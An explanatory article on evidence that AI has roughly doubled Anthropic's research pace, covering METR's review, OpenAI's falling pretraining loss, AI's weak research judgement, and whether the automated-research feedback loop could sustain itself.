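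Anthropic had been moving towards METR's conclusion for months. In April it described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. In the public version of its August report, it said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. By that estimate, the public statement was accurate but left out how close the company was to 2.

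The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

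### How much help would a doubling take?

If AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why.

AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and there is no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the necessary increase in labour today may be about tenfold, though she stresses that this is very uncertain.

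She uses "tenfold" to mean that each researcher effectively got ten days to work for every day that passed outside. She doubts Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people, because a team of ten doesn't finish a job ten times as fast as one person.

Her figure is close to the twelvefold gain that some staff report, but it is four times Kwa's estimate from July. AI's help may have grown rapidly in the intervening months, and Kwa's estimate covers only coding agents. Something besides AI's labour may also have been speeding Anthropic up.

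### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

The twofold speed-up in the progress of Anthropic's models in late 2025 may be a delayed benefit of a change that OpenAI, its main rival, made earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, that progress across the industry sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason at length. Progress in Anthropic's models did not accelerate then. If AI's help had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, we might expect the industry's leading edge to be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't moving that fast.

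This would also help explain why METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers, since some of their acceleration may have come before October 2025. But Anthropic was already improving its models a good deal after pretraining before its trend changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores ten points higher on AECI. It came out eight months later, so that gain matches about the old rate of progress. A much larger investment in reinforcement learning might still have caused the change in late 2025.

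If Anthropic's progress sped up because the company was catching up on reinforcement learning, the new rate should roughly hold. If the main cause was AI's growing contribution, progress should speed up again, unless the extra help only makes up for harder problems.

Another possible cause is computing power for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research computing both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect. Applying that to METR's 80% would reduce the share due to AI's labour to 44%, and Tadepalli also puts it below half.

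METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't necessarily answer him, because a company can spend much more on experiments without making its final training runs larger. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. This supports METR's view of the training runs, but doesn't show how many chips were used to find the methods behind them.

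Separating AI's contribution from that of the chips it made worth buying may not matter much for forecasting Anthropic's progress next year, but it matters a great deal for predicting a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without the extra chips.

### OpenAI's falling loss

In November, OpenAI published a very different sign of acceleration when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The better a model predicts text, the lower its loss, and small differences matter. If a model gives a 40% probability to the text that actually comes next, the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. At 42%, the loss is about 0.87.

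OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

That does not mean OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the company had built up a backlog of unapplied research (*gw's Shortform*). OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the codename for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used its spare computing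 power for larger runs.

The timing fits well, but the backlog would have to be large. At the new rate, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November. Two years at the old rate would have lowered it by only 0.044. But the old rate may have been so low because OpenAI had trouble scaling up, and larger training runs would explain some of the remaining drop. Pachocki says AI might help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think AI was the main cause of this year's drop.

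On 4 December, Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. In the post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his examples.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
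| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, so someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress between them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3.

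Developers can also shift their loss figures by changing the training setup or the test format. Each company measures loss on its own code, so we can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not their loss values. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than the others and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

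The measures differ on whether and when progress sped up. OpenAI's loss data show a sharp change in early 2026, but two benchmark indexes, ECI and MCI, don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation that METR offered in a research note on 5 December. The explanation is that models differ in how well they use the extra text they can write while working on a problem. For example, a new model might predict text much better than an older one but gain less from reasoning at length, and the two effects could partly cancel out in its benchmark scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note has had less review than its usual reports.

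### What AI researchers still do badly

The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. AI does worse when success is a matter of judgement.

The August study that Salvaggio describes was well designed. Authors judged AI agents' attempts at the questions from their own unpublished papers, so they knew the problems well and the agents couldn't have learned the answers from published work. The authors might have been biased towards their own approaches, but that wouldn't easily explain why the agents managed the engineering and still failed to recognise dead ends. A thousand agents that kept pursuing dead ends could waste most of a company's chips, while a person doing so might waste a week.

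METR found a similar gap when it updated its time-horizon measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

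All of this is consistent with the estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. People can choose the directions while AI does the work much faster, and Anthropic said in April that its gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

### Why a doubling might not continue

The speed of progress can double once even if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. Suppose a company has been tripling its software efficiency every year while adding just enough people and chips to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. AI then doubles the company's total research effort. The table shows the result if r is 0.8 and there is no duplicated effort.

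| Months since AI began to help | Pace if AI's help stays at double | Help needed to keep the pace at double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times the old pace | 2 times the effort |
| 6 | 1.34 times | 4 times |
| 12 | 1.15 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 1.03 times | 31 times |

If AI's help never grows, progress falls almost back to its old pace within two years, because the company has used up the easier ideas sooner. The software ends up about 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been without that help. To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI's contribution has to keep growing.

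If Anthropic has moved at double speed for a whole year because of AI, AI's contribution has probably grown a lot during that year, but this doesn't show that r is above 1. While people still do some of the research, AI can contribute more by taking over more of their tasks. Once it has taken over all of them, AI labour on a fixed stock of chips grows only as fast as the software improves, and with an r of 0.8 that is too slow to maintain the pace of progress. The doubling is therefore compatible with Naam's estimate that the present loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

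In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. He breaks the loop into three links.

- Better AI provides more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour.
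- More labour produces more research, even without more chips. He changed his mind only slightly here. Progress has doubled without a shortage of chips stopping it, but one could still appear later.
- More research produces better AI. He thinks this link is a little stronger than he did before, since reinforcement learning seems to have made progress easier for a while.

Tadepalli's argument weakens the case for the second link. If Anthropic gave its more productive researchers many more chips, its doubled pace is weak evidence of what extra labour could achieve without the added chips.

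Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, drew bolder conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, since 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 when speed-ups multiply. That is five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

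Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They were right to change their forecasts after such a surprise, but the surprise is also a reason to be cautious about the new ones. Several of their methods extend recent trends along a straight line or an exponential curve, including the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated. If research judgement is the last and hardest part to automate, those trends could slow just before research is fully automated.

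### What would show that the loop sustains itself?

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept accelerating while a company's hardware and staff stayed the same. Nobody has run this test, and leading companies have little reason to. According to Kwa, computing power is tripling every year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6-fold under Greenblatt's formula. Any measurement of the loop has to separate its effect from this growth and from hiring.

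Better records would make that easier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does and how they allocate their computing power. It also says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. If research computing had grown as fast as Tadepalli suspects, such records would show it.

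Limiting computing power could provide a more direct test. Suppose several companies agreed to stop adding chips for a year and kept their research teams the same size. If each doubling of software efficiency then took longer than the last, the loop would be too weak to accelerate by itself. If each doubling came faster, AI would be supplying the extra effort. But the acceleration might come only from AI taking over the remaining human tasks, so to show that r is above 1, it would have to continue after AI was doing all of the research.
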